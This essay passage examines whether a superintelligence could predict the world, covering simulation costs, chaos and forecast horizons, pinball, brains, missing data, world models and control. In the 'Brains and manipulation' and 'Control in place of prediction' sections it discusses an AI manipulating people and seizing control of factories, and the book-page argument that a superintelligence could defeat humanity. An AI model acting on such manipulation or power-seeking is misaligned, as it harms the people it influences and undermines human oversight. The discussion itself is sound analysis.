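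The astrophysicist Franco Vazza made similar estimates in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025) to test the idea that our world is a computer simulation. The paper considers three simulations. Two include details as small as the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, where current theories of space stop working. The third is a low-resolution Earth with details no smaller than 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres. Vazza chose that size because physicists have detected neutrinos with such short wavelengths, and neutrinos can pass through the whole planet. The energies are those needed to erase each bit once at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space.

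| Simulation | Bits | Energy in joules |
|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| Earth, full resolution | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁵² |
| Earth, low resolution | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ |

The first energy is about 10³⁰ times what the visible universe contains. The second would require turning more than a hundred thousand Suns entirely into energy. The third is only about two minutes of sunlight, but the low-resolution Earth would run very slowly because it would have to advance in steps of 4 × 10⁻³² seconds to follow the neutrinos. Even on a computer made from a black hole, one simulated second would take between 4 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or roughly 1 million to 100 million years. With steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, about the shortest time anyone has measured in a laboratory, it would take between 40 seconds and a few hours.

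These figures rest on questionable assumptions. The full-resolution numbers come from Bekenstein's limit, which is the most information that anything with the Earth's mass and size could hold. At around ten bits per atom, the Earth's actual entropy is about 10⁵¹ bits, a trillion trillion times less than Vazza's figure. The low-resolution estimate happens to be close to this, but Vazza reached it by scaling the limit down in proportion to the area of the smallest detail, and describes this only as the most conservative choice. A model of the weather or of people also probably wouldn't need to resolve neutrinos.

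In the blog post *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, Edge and Brown (2026) object that Vazza's *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* refuted something nobody had proposed. They accept that the calculations are probably right, but argue that a simulation would only have to give its inhabitants convincing experiences, just as a video game shows a wall without simulating its molecules. Bostrom had already made the same complaint, that a simulator could leave out whatever nobody was looking at and fill in details on demand. Vazza (2026) stood by the result in a reply on Mastodon and added that the paper tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test.

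Edge and Brown have a good point about simulated worlds, but it doesn't make omniscience any easier to achieve. If someone drills into a simulated wall, the simulator can invent any plausible pipes, whereas a system that makes predictions about a real wall has to know where the pipes are. It can leave out details only if they don't affect the answer.

### The whole and its parts

The objection is strongest when the model has to cover everything, including the computer. Suppose the computer's memory can hold *m* bits, and the rest of the universe takes *n* bits to describe. The memory has 2^*m* possible states, while the universe as a whole has 2^(*m*+*n*), so the memory has too few states to give each state of the universe its own record. If *m* were larger than *n*, the computer could keep a full record of everything outside itself, but it would then have to make up most of the universe,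 and the record would still leave the computer out. The computer also could not keep bringing in matter from further away without limit. Davies argues in *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound* that the finite age of the universe and the existence of cosmic horizons leave only a finite region with finite resources.

This argument has a gap. It shows that no memory could record whichever state the universe happened to be in, but the actual state might be special. If the universe began in a simple state and followed simple deterministic laws, a program short enough for a computer to store easily would imply everything that ever happened. To answer a query about the present, however, the computer would have to run the program through the whole history of the universe, including the part where it was running the program, and there are separate proofs about how far a machine can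 predict itself. If quantum events are truly random, the program would also need extra bits to specify how each one turned out.

None of this prevents a computer from modelling something smaller or simpler than itself. *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024) raises the possibility that our universe contains a computer simulating another universe. The memory needed to model the air in the room would weigh four tonnes at one bit per atom. By Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter, a computer of that mass could perform about 4 × 10⁴³ operations per second. The air has about 4 × 10³⁶ collisions per second, so the computer would have ten million operations for each one. Nobody can build such a machine, but these limits do not rule out one that follows every molecule in real time, at least if it can treat the collisions classically.

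A snapshot of the brain of the person by the window would fit within the same limits. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, and the same mass of water has an entropy of about 6 × 10²⁶ bits. At one bit per atom, the memory for the snapshot would weigh nearly 60 kilograms. Storing an exact quantum state would require quantum memory instead. A useful model would also have to include outside inputs to the brain, such as a knock at the door.

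A computer can also model very large systems if the model can be coarse. Vazza has estimated that on the order of 10¹⁶ bits are enough to describe statistically the large-scale evolution of the cosmic web, the network of galaxies and gas that fills the observable universe. A few thousand one-terabyte drives could hold that, whereas describing the same universe at full resolution would take 10¹²⁴ bits. The coarse model cannot predict whether someone will open a window, but it covers a region more than 90 billion light years across.

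## The objection that the needed information cannot be obtained

Heninger and Johnson argue that a superintelligence would fail at many predictions even if it had as much compute and memory as the laws of physics allow, because nobody can learn the starting state of anything exactly, and chaos magnifies whatever error remains. Larger or cheaper computers would therefore not overcome their objection. For example, a computer with enough memory to track every molecule of air in a room would be useless for that task until someone had found out where the molecules were.

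People who raise this objection accept, at least for argument's sake, Laplace's idea that exact data and exact laws would give an exact forecast, but they point out that some error is always present. Instruments read to a limited number of digits, computers round their numbers, physicists have tested their theories only under certain conditions, and a lorry passing the building shakes the air in the room. Better engineering can reduce these errors, but it can't remove the quantum uncertainty in a particle's position and momentum.

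### How much time a better measurement buys

Suppose a measurement is off by a small amount ε₀, and the error grows on average by the same factor every second. After *t* seconds the error is

ε(*t*) = ε₀ e^(λ*t*),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches δ, the largest error the user can tolerate. Setting ε₀e^(λ*T*) equal to δ and solving for *T* gives the forecast horizon, which is how far ahead anyone can usefully predict:

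*T* ≈ (1/λ) ln(δ/ε₀).

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) gives the same formula with an extra constant that depends on the system. If an instrument becomes ten times more precise, ε₀ falls to a tenth of its previous value and *T* rises by (ln 10)/λ, about 2.3/λ. This gain is the same whether the error shrinks from a millimetre to a tenth of a millimetre or from the width of an atom to a tenth of that width.

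Curry Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, illustrates this with an object whose position *x*, in metres, changes once a second to *x*² − 1.9. Starting at 0.5, it moves to −1.65, then to 0.8225, and never settles into a repeating pattern. Each step multiplies a small error in *x* by 2|*x*|. The error more than triples in the step from −1.65 but shrinks by a fifth three steps later, when *x* is about −0.4. Guinn's results imply that the error grows by about 73% a second on average, so λ is about 0.55.

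If the measured starting position is off by one ångström (10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom), the forecast fails after 49 seconds. Guinn counts it as failed when it differs from the true value by more than 50%. A measurement a million times more precise extends the forecast to only 74 seconds, so each tenfold gain in precision adds about 4.2 seconds. With an error as small as the Planck length, the forecast lasts about 154 seconds. Forecasting an hour ahead would require the starting position in metres to roughly 850 decimal places, while the Planck length is at the 35th decimal place.

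Guinn also tested a case of the three-body problem, in which three objects move under each other's gravity. An error of one ångström gave a horizon of 1,865 seconds, and an error of 10⁻³⁵ metres gave 10,394 seconds, 5.6 times as long. Each tenfold gain in precision therefore added about 340 seconds, far more than in the simpler example, because the errors grew more slowly.

A system can be chaotic without limiting any forecast that people care about. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle as a possible example. If this motion is chaotic, errors in forecasting it probably take at least 100,000 years to grow appreciably.

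### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates the horizon for a simplified pinball table. Three disks of radius *R* = 2 centimetres are arranged in a triangle, with gaps of *L* = 5 centimetres between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball bounces from disk to disk without losing speed.

Two possible paths for the ball, parallel and a tiny distance *d* apart, strike the disk at angles that differ by at least *d*/*R* because the disk is curved. Reflection doubles the difference, so the paths separate at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*. After crossing the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2*L*/*R*, which is 5. After twelve bounces, an error of one ångström has grown to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict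 whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

Heninger treats the width of an atom as the finest precision that quantum mechanics allows. That limit is too strict for a pinball, because the uncertainty principle allows a heavy object a much more precise position than a light one. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the error at the first disk could be as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres. The formula then gives about 22 predictable bounces. A measurement ten million times more precise would therefore add ten bounces, and a real ball would be predictable for fewer than 22, because the ball and the disks have surfaces made of vibrating atoms.

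Heninger and Johnson say tasks like predicting a pinball's path have a low ceiling, meaning that even the best possible performance is poor. AI Impacts contrasts pinball with chess, where computers have beaten the best humans since 1997. A superintelligence with better cameras might predict the ball's eighth bounce when a person could not, but it too would soon be unable to predict further bounces.

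Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. According to a reply to *You can't predict a game of pinball* on LessWrong, control usually works this way. The limit therefore applies to predicting the bounces, and the limit on playing well may be much higher.

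### What stays predictable

Chaos often makes a system's exact behavior unpredictable while its statistics remain predictable. In Guinn's example, a forecaster with only a rough measurement can be certain that the object will always stay between −2 and 2. By running the rule for a long time, the forecaster could also learn how often the object visits each part of that range. Heninger and Johnson expect that a superintelligence could predict such statistics better than people do. It could also generate realistic imitations of a chaotic system, though they would not match what the real system does next.

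Heninger and Johnson then describe two harder kinds of chaos. In a non-stationary system, the statistics themselves change unpredictably. A multistable system has several long-run patterns, and which one it follows depends on its starting state. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) mentions a nerve cell of the mollusc *Aplysia californica* that showed two stable patterns along with irregular bursts of firing. A forecaster who can't tell which pattern a system will follow can't rely on the statistics of either. Even then, some regularities may survive, such as the way a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small eddies. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find regularities that people have missed but could not recover the lost detail.

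### Brains and manipulation

Heninger and Johnson make more cautious claims about people. They think chaos likely makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, but consider it only plausible that some human abilities depend on chaos amplifying uncertainty from the atomic scale.

The evidence for chaos is strongest in small groups of neurons. Connected neurons from a guinea pig's brain behaved chaotically, and errors in estimates of their state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. Cells in the retina respond regularly to slow flashes of light, but chaotically when there are more than about fifteen flashes a second. To study the whole brain, researchers mostly rely on electrodes on the scalp, each of which records millions of neurons at once. Researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or noise. Recordings of epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic,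 with errors doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

AI Impacts concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching it within about a second. This doesn't follow from the error-doubling times alone, because how long the copy keeps matching also depends on how accurate it is at the start. If it were accurate to one part in a billion, the error would have to double about thirty times to become as large as the signal. That would take less than a third of a second for the guinea-pig cells and about twelve seconds for a seizure, both too short to plan a conversation.

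But chaos in some cells doesn't make the person unpredictable. If neurons fire reliably even though the proteins inside them jostle at random, the randomness averages out. It affects behaviour only if every level from molecules to the whole brain passes it on, and AI Impacts found no direct evidence that human brains amplify quantum effects in this way. AI Impacts does suspect that chaos is useful to brains, since evolution would otherwise have removed more of it. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational analysis suggesting that chaos could help brains estimate probabilities.

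If people are partly unpredictable, a superintelligence might find them harder to manipulate. AI Impacts ridicules a story in which an AI's remark slightly alters a listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with the AI in control of factories. At some point such a plan would depend on something chaotic. The objection is much weaker against ordinary manipulation. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post points out that people manipulate each other all the time without any special intelligence. Someone who wants the window open can make the room stuffy and wait, without knowing exactly when the person beside it will get up.

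### Does a short horizon make a superintelligence only modestly better?

Guinn draws a much broader conclusion than Heninger and Johnson. He treats intelligence as the ability to predict the future and plan for it, and argues that exponentially more computing brings only linear gains in that ability. He therefore expects superintelligent machines to be only marginally better than humans, if at all.

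Besides chaos, he relies on an experiment with the chess program Stockfish. He took 100 positions from the middle of games and had it search for the best move in each, repeatedly doubling the number of positions it could examine. Beyond about half a million, each doubling changed its choice only about 5% of the time. He also argues that neural networks stop improving beyond a certain amount of data or number of layers.

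The chess experiment compares a program with itself, so it doesn't measure how far the program is ahead of people. Small differences can also matter a lot in a contest. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* itself estimates that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games. Similarly, a trader who can predict the market five seconds further ahead than everyone else can dominate trading.

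A larger gap in the argument from chaos is that the horizon formula gives how much further ahead better measurements would extend a forecast, but not how close humans already are to the best possible forecast. The formula also does not apply to tasks that involve no chaotic system. Someone trying to prove a theorem, for example, has the complete statement of the problem from the start, so there is no measurement error to grow.

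A result from later in 2020 fits badly with Guinn's conclusion. DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. Researchers had worked on this problem for half a century. AlphaFold 2 finished far ahead of every other team, and for about two thirds of the proteins its predictions were nearly as accurate as laboratory measurements.

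Heninger and Johnson themselves say that many tasks undoubtedly leave plenty of room to outperform humans. AI Impacts also discusses Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's argument that humans with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because intelligence helps less with long-term goals. It finds this unlikely, since intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic situations. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also accepts that chaos limits a superintelligence but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity.

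### Lost, unmeasured and slow

Chaos limits forecasts even when someone has measured the present well. For many questions, nobody has the measurements at all.

Some of the missing information once existed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil hopes to use AI to bring back his dead father. According to the book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has fifty boxes of his father's letters, music, bills and other papers, and he expects the AI to add DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew his father. This evidence would narrow down what his father was like. But if his father had a favourite tune that he never mentioned and that left no trace in the papers, two reconstructions with different favourite tunes would fit the evidence equally well. A better reasoner could only estimate their probabilities more accurately.

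In principle, information about the past may survive, because the basic laws of physics never turn two different states into one. Traces of an old conversation would remain in the motion of air molecules and in light that left the Earth long ago. But nobody can catch up with the light, and working backwards from the molecules would mean retracing every collision since, with errors growing as they do in a forecast.

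Other facts are available now, but nobody has measured them. AI Impacts argues that even a superintelligence could not measure the thermal motion of atoms, because it could then sort fast molecules from slow ones and break the second law of thermodynamics, like the demon James Clerk Maxwell imagined. This conclusion is too strong. The demon has to record what it learns and eventually erase the record, and erasing releases enough heat, by Landauer's calculation, to preserve the second law. Thermodynamics therefore makes such measurements require energy but does not forbid them. For the air in the room, the harder problem is measuring 10²⁷ molecules before their next collisions, with instruments that themselves disturb the air.

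In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker contrasts Laplace's demon, which has all the data, with a real knower, which has to gather information about the world "one domain at a time". He argues that reading the whole internet would not be enough, because it holds a finite amount of data. For example, if nobody has recorded how often a certain window sticks in damp weather, the answer isn't online, and someone has to test the window to find out.

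Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, uses the word "thinkism" for the idea that thinking alone can solve the world's problems. He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without building a collider. He adds that experiments on living things take days, months or years, because a super AI can't speed up the metabolism of the cells it is studying. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but someone must still check the simulation against real cells, which grow at their normal speed.

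*Marginal Returns to Intelligence* lists slow experiments and missing data among five limits on what intelligence can speed up. It is an interactive summary of *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A reader discussing the essay doubts that anyone can be confident these limits are unavoidable. The reader notes that the biggest advances in biology came from a few general tools that let researchers measure or alter living things directly. A better scientist might invent more such tools, run a thousand experiments at once, or find an early sign that predicts a slow result. But someone would still have to follow patients for years to confirm that the early sign predicts what happens to them.

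### Skills that need practice

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, applies a similar argument to skills. Reed thinks that getting good at most things takes practice, and that AI companies don't have the data their models would need to practise. Reed therefore disagrees with the many people who expect that once AI can do AI research, it will soon improve itself inside a data centre until it surpasses humans at everything.

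Reed argues that for most tasks, the available text describes the work but does not record the steps involved. Programming is the main exception, because the code people have put online is itself the finished work. A model can write well about strategy in the card game *Dominion* and still play it badly. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example would not help a model that had no relevant examples.

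An AI could generate practice data in a simulation, but Reed argues that it would have no way to tell whether it was learning the right thing from the simulation. He reports that even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects. For a business, the missing information may not exist yet, because what customers will pay for a new product depends on choices they have not made. Here Reed draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that markets reveal knowledge that nobody could collect in advance.

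Reed does not claim that superintelligence is impossible. He expects companies to collect the missing data by putting AI to work throughout the economy, which would make progress slower and more visible. He says his claim about what data companies have is partly a guess. Much depends on how far practice at one task improves performance at another. If a system can learn a new job from a few days of doing it, the lack of existing records matters much less. Reed doubts that a company could develop such a system without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

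### How much a better reasoner can get from little data

People who say that data are missing may be judging by how much humans learn from data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, argues in *That Alien Message* (2008) that humans learn only a tiny part of what they could from their observations.

Yudkowsky tells a story about a world where the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are common. One day stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and astronomers read the changes as bits. After about seven weeks they have 4,194,304 bits, which seem to form a picture. The next picture takes ten years to arrive. By then physicists have worked out that the first may show objects in a space with five dimensions, and from a few more pictures they learn much of the physics of that space. The senders turn out to be slow and not very intelligent, and humanity eventually outwits them. Yudkowsky's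 point is that a fast superintelligence could be in humanity's position, with people as the slow senders.

He accepts that one more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Twenty bits could therefore single out one hypothesis among about a million equally likely ones. Much of the message in the story is redundant, but a small fraction of its four million bits would still be enough to choose among unimaginably many theories. Under Solomonoff induction, about 10,000 informative bits could be enough to make a theory 10,000 bits long the most probable, and one webcam image can contain millions of bits.

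Yudkowsky goes on to claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The theory might not be its leading one, but it would be under direct consideration. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal disputes this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023).

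titotal agrees that the first few frames would be very informative. From two images of an apple that has turned slightly, a good reasoner might infer that the world contains solid objects in three dimensions. A third frame could suggest acceleration. After that the returns diminish quickly, because frame 21 contains little that the first twenty did not.

The video also contains almost no information about what causes the fall. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but two falling apples don't visibly move towards each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds it would move each apple about a billionth of a metre (titotal's figure is smaller because of an arithmetic error). A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in a laboratory,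 but he needed heavy balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

A reasoner with only the video would have simpler explanations than Newton's, which requires an unseen object some 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. titotal reveals that the post's images of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made without using either Newton's or Einstein's law of gravity.

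Part of the disagreement is about what Yudkowsky claimed. titotal takes him to mean that the frames would make general relativity fairly likely. If he meant only that it would be among the hypotheses considered, the claim is easy to defend, because Solomonoff induction gives every computable theory some weight before the first frame arrives. The frames themselves would add little. For an apple falling one metre, Newton's theory and Einstein's differ by at most about a billionth of a metre, which is less than a millionth of a pixel if each pixel covers a millimetre. The frames therefore leave the ratio of the two theories' weights almost unchanged, as the sensor readings did for the red book and the blue one.

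Yudkowsky's account of the limit allows for this objection, since he notes that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. titotal thinks an AI could have worked out the laws of physics far faster than people did, given the same experiments. One of the main pieces of evidence for general relativity is that Mercury's orbit turns about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts. A much better reasoner might have needed fewer observations to notice this, but it would still have needed a telescope and had to wait for Mercury to move.

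## The view that a superintelligence does not need omniscience

Someone can accept every limit described so far and still expect AI systems to become far more capable than people. The commenter who complained about *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* holds both views and thinks each deserved its own post. The views are compatible because people are so far from perfect knowledge that a machine could fall well short of it and still far surpass them.

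To show how far an AI could surpass humans without being omniscient, the commenter describes one that imitates ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, who think at 100 times human speed, work together and operate trillions of robot bodies. This AI still couldn't predict a pinball's path beyond a dozen or two bounces, but in a year it would do 10¹⁵ person-years of thinking, as much as everyone now alive could do in about 120,000 years.

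Adding more thinkers doesn't speed up everything in proportion. Cells in a dish, for example, would grow no faster. But the commenter's AI could waste nearly all its effort and still be superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. The commenter's AI would match those experts' total hours of thought in about a hundredth of a second.

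*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies on similar advantages. Physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, never sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences. The page adds that being far superior in only one or two respects might be decisive, since fairly small advantages in technology and planning have often let one group of humans defeat another. None of these advantages requires knowing the world in more detail than people already do.

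### Models that leave things out

A world model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). People's models capture such properties at several levels at once. Someone preparing a meeting may think about the temperature of the room, the catch on the window and the colleague who hates draughts, without working out any of them from the others.

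A reader of *Alignment as Translation* expected AI systems to model the world at several levels, and asked why Wentworth assumed they would model it at a low level. Wentworth agreed that systems with limited compute and information would often learn models with several levels. But he thought systems with abundant compute and information would not need the higher levels, because modelling the lowest level directly would predict better.

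In the ideal case, discarding information can never improve the best possible forecast, but it may not make the forecast worse either. For example, knowing the positions of the molecules in a room adds almost nothing to a thermometer reading if the goal is to predict how warm the room will be at six.

Wentworth focused on the low level mainly for another reason. If an AI did use high-level variables, those variables would help people state their wishes only if they resembled human ones. He saw no reason to expect that unless the low-level structure of the world favoured certain variables. Much of his later work looks for such variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents whose models make the same predictions about everything observable but use different hidden variables, and ask what would guarantee that one agent's concepts translate into the other's.

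His post *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) explains why most microscopic detail might be irrelevant at a distance. In the children's game of Telephone, players whisper a message down a line, and it usually arrives garbled. Physics works similarly, because an event affects distant places only through what lies in between. For example, a toaster warms a distant thermometer through many layers of air.

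No layer can add information about the toaster, so the amount can only fall or stay the same. It can't fall below zero, so it eventually levels off, and from then on each layer passes on whatever is left almost perfectly. The post proves that perfect transmission requires a quantity that can be calculated from either of two neighbouring layers with the same result. In a sealed box of gas, where the layers are successive moments, the energy, the volume and the number of molecules are such quantities. Everything else about the molecules eventually becomes useless for prediction.

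Information can also survive by being in many places at once. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a third, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with a typical error of one millimetre per cut. After sixteen rounds, each of the 65,536 new pieces is typically off by four millimetres. But the average length of the pieces in the last round is typically off by only about one millimetre, however many rounds there are. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth gives the example of a gear. An observer can tell how fast the whole gear is turning from any part of it. Once the observer knows that speed, the rattling of one chunk of metal gives no information about the rattling of a distant chunk.

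Microscopic details can have large distant effects in a chaotic system, and the theorem does not imply otherwise. Wentworth's conclusion about the gas depends on chaos amplifying quantum uncertainty until the details no longer help a forecaster. Under exact, reversible laws with no randomness, the later positions of the molecules would determine the earlier ones, so Laplace's intellect would lose no information. For a real forecaster looking far ahead, a few conserved quantities may be as useful as the best microscopic measurements, which weakens Wentworth's earlier claim that the low level gives better predictions.

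It is unclear how much this helps with people, because a brain preserves far more information than a box of gas does. The person by the window may remember for years that the catch sticks, and a good model of that person has to include the memory. One reader of *The Telephone Theorem* objects that it gives no general way to find the quantities that survive. The reader also notes that the proof is about inferring one fixed source from increasingly distant evidence, whereas a forecaster usually wants to know which facts about nearby things help predict many distant things.

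### Hassabis's conjecture

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more optimistic about what software can learn. In his December 2024 Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, he conjectured that any pattern in nature "can be efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm", meaning one that runs on an ordinary, non-quantum computer.

Hassabis's main example is AlphaFold 2. A typical protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, too many to check one by one in the age of the universe, yet real proteins fold within milliseconds. He infers that something about the physics must guide them to the right shape. AlphaFold 2 learned enough of the resulting patterns from about 170,000 known proteins to search only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Training took a lot of computation, but it lets the system make each later prediction with little.

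Demis Hassabis gave a more general reason in a 2025 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. Evolution has shaped living things, weathering has shaped mountains, and only stable orbits have lasted. If natural systems have all survived some kind of selection, they are not random, and a neural network may be able to learn their structure. Factorising large numbers might be an exception, because there may be no pattern to learn. He also thought chaotic systems could be difficult to model. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, he put the idea more cautiously: "maybe in the limit most natural systems" can be simulated or learned.

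The conjecture is about patterns, so it doesn't imply that anyone could know the positions of the molecules in a room. It also needs a definition of "pattern" that doesn't depend on what algorithms can learn, or it would be true by definition. Learning a system's rules may not be enough to predict it quickly. Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, treats computational irreducibility as a hard limit that remains even after scientists have found the rules.

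The word "efficiently" is also a problem. Most computer scientists believe in one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If they exist, some processes that a computer can easily run are impossible to learn efficiently from their output. But a learner may not have to learn the process, and *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty et al., 2026) proves this for a particular kind of task. Suppose that every morning a learner sees the weather and has to say whether the window will stick. The weather may follow any process that a computer could simulate in a reasonable time, and the learner doesn't know which. If a fixed rule from a simple enough class determines whether the window sticks, one algorithm is guaranteed to make mistakes on a share of days that tends to zero.

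That learner learns only what the weather means for the window, without forecasting the weather itself. Its running time grows exponentially with the flexibility of the class of rules, and the guarantee fails if no rule in the class is exactly right. Still, the result proves that a system can reliably answer a useful question without being able to reproduce the process that determines the answer.

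### Control in place of prediction

People on LessWrong objected to Heninger and Johnson that an intelligent agent can act on the world as well as predict it, and can choose actions that work whatever happens. A thermostat similarly keeps a room at 20 °C without forecasting the weather. Good pinball players choose such actions when they keep the ball away from the bumpers. An agent that needs fresh air in the room by six could fit a motor to the window instead of predicting when somebody will open it. One commenter adds that even a system that only answers questions could give people plans that don't depend on unpredictable events.

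Control can work even in a chaotic system. In Guinn's example, an object moves each second from *x* to *x*² − 1.9. At one position, about −0.966 metres, the rule leaves the object where it is. Without control, the object never settles there, because any small deviation nearly doubles every second. Suppose a controller can measure the position to within a millimetre and push the object by up to a centimetre each second. It waits until the object comes within four millimetres of the special position, which usually takes less than half an hour. Then it predicts the object's next position and pushes just enough to cancel the deviation. The object stays within about two millimetres of the special position for as long as the controller keeps working.

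If the object were not controlled, a forecaster who knew its starting position to within the width of an atom would lose track of it after 49 seconds. The controller can use an instrument ten million times less precise because it never has to predict more than one second ahead. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke described the general method in 1990.

One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post goes further and calls chaotic systems "steerable", since a tiny push can have a large effect later. For Guinn's object, a push of one ångström grows to about a metre in 42 seconds. But to choose the right push, the controller must predict where the object would otherwise be 42 seconds later. If it knows the position only to within a millimetre, its forecast fails after about 13 seconds, and the tiny push is useless. Steering with a tiny push therefore requires measuring the object's position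 to a precision finer than the size of the push. Another commenter concludes that no agent can control more than it can predict.

The controller also has to keep pushing the object, which otherwise begins to wander again within about ten seconds. One commenter applies this to manipulation. If a person's thinking is so chaotic that an AI must keep intervening to guide it, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to clear the AI's influence. This is reassuring only if the AI's messages have no lasting effects, and ordinary persuasion often has them.

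Other agents make control harder still, because they can resist. A less intelligent opponent who reacts sooner may undo each small push before it grows. An opponent can also act at random. Someone who chooses rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die will, on average, win, lose and draw a third of the games each, however intelligent the other player is. This works because the three choices are equally good. In chess most moves are bad, so a player who chose them at random would lose quickly.

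In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to distinguish predicting an agent's actions from predicting its success. People can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17, since they would have to play as well as it does, but they can easily predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the smarter a superintelligence was, the harder its actions would be to predict and the easier it would be to predict its success.

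Stockfish also lacks complete knowledge of chess. The rules determine the result of perfect play from every position, but the program can examine only a small part of what follows from them. It beats people because it works out more than they do. Chess suits this argument unusually well because Stockfish always has complete information about where the pieces are, and both sides start with the same forces. It could not win if it had only a king left.

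### How good a model does a capable agent need?

Even if control can replace much prediction, an agent that can achieve many different multi-step goals must contain a model of the world, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models*. Their result limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could come from sensing and reacting alone.

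Suppose that pushing a window handle opens the window nine times out of ten. An observer asks an agent to try the handle 50 times and lets it bet, by its first action, that the window will open either at most 40 times or more than 40 times. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome. The observer then repeats the question with other thresholds. The agent should switch bets at a threshold of about 45, which is nine-tenths of 50, so the observer can work out the probability from the agent's choices alone.

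The theorem makes this precise. Let *n* be the largest number of successive subgoals that the agent can handle, and let *δ* be its failure rate, so that it succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent would. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the recovered probability is off by at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

With a failure rate of 10%, the error for the window handle is at most 4.5 percentage points for goals of up to 101 steps, and at most 0.45 points for goals of up to 10,001 steps. The bound is much weaker for rare events. If the handle breaks once in a thousand pushes, the same agent with 101-step goals could be wrong by almost five times that probability, so it might not have learned that the handle can break. A second theorem shows that an agent that only pursues immediate results needs no model.

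Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The agent must know the probability of moving from one state to another, in an environment with a finite number of states that it can fully observe and rules that don't change. The states can be as coarse as "shut", "open" and "stuck", so an agent with goals about the window needs only a few probabilities. It would need a model of the molecules only if it could bring about any chosen sequence of molecular arrangements. The theorem also compares the agent with the best possible agent, so it doesn't have to succeed where no agent could.

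*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes act at random and can't observe everything, provided their failure rate is below one half. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it may not need to know the underlying world.

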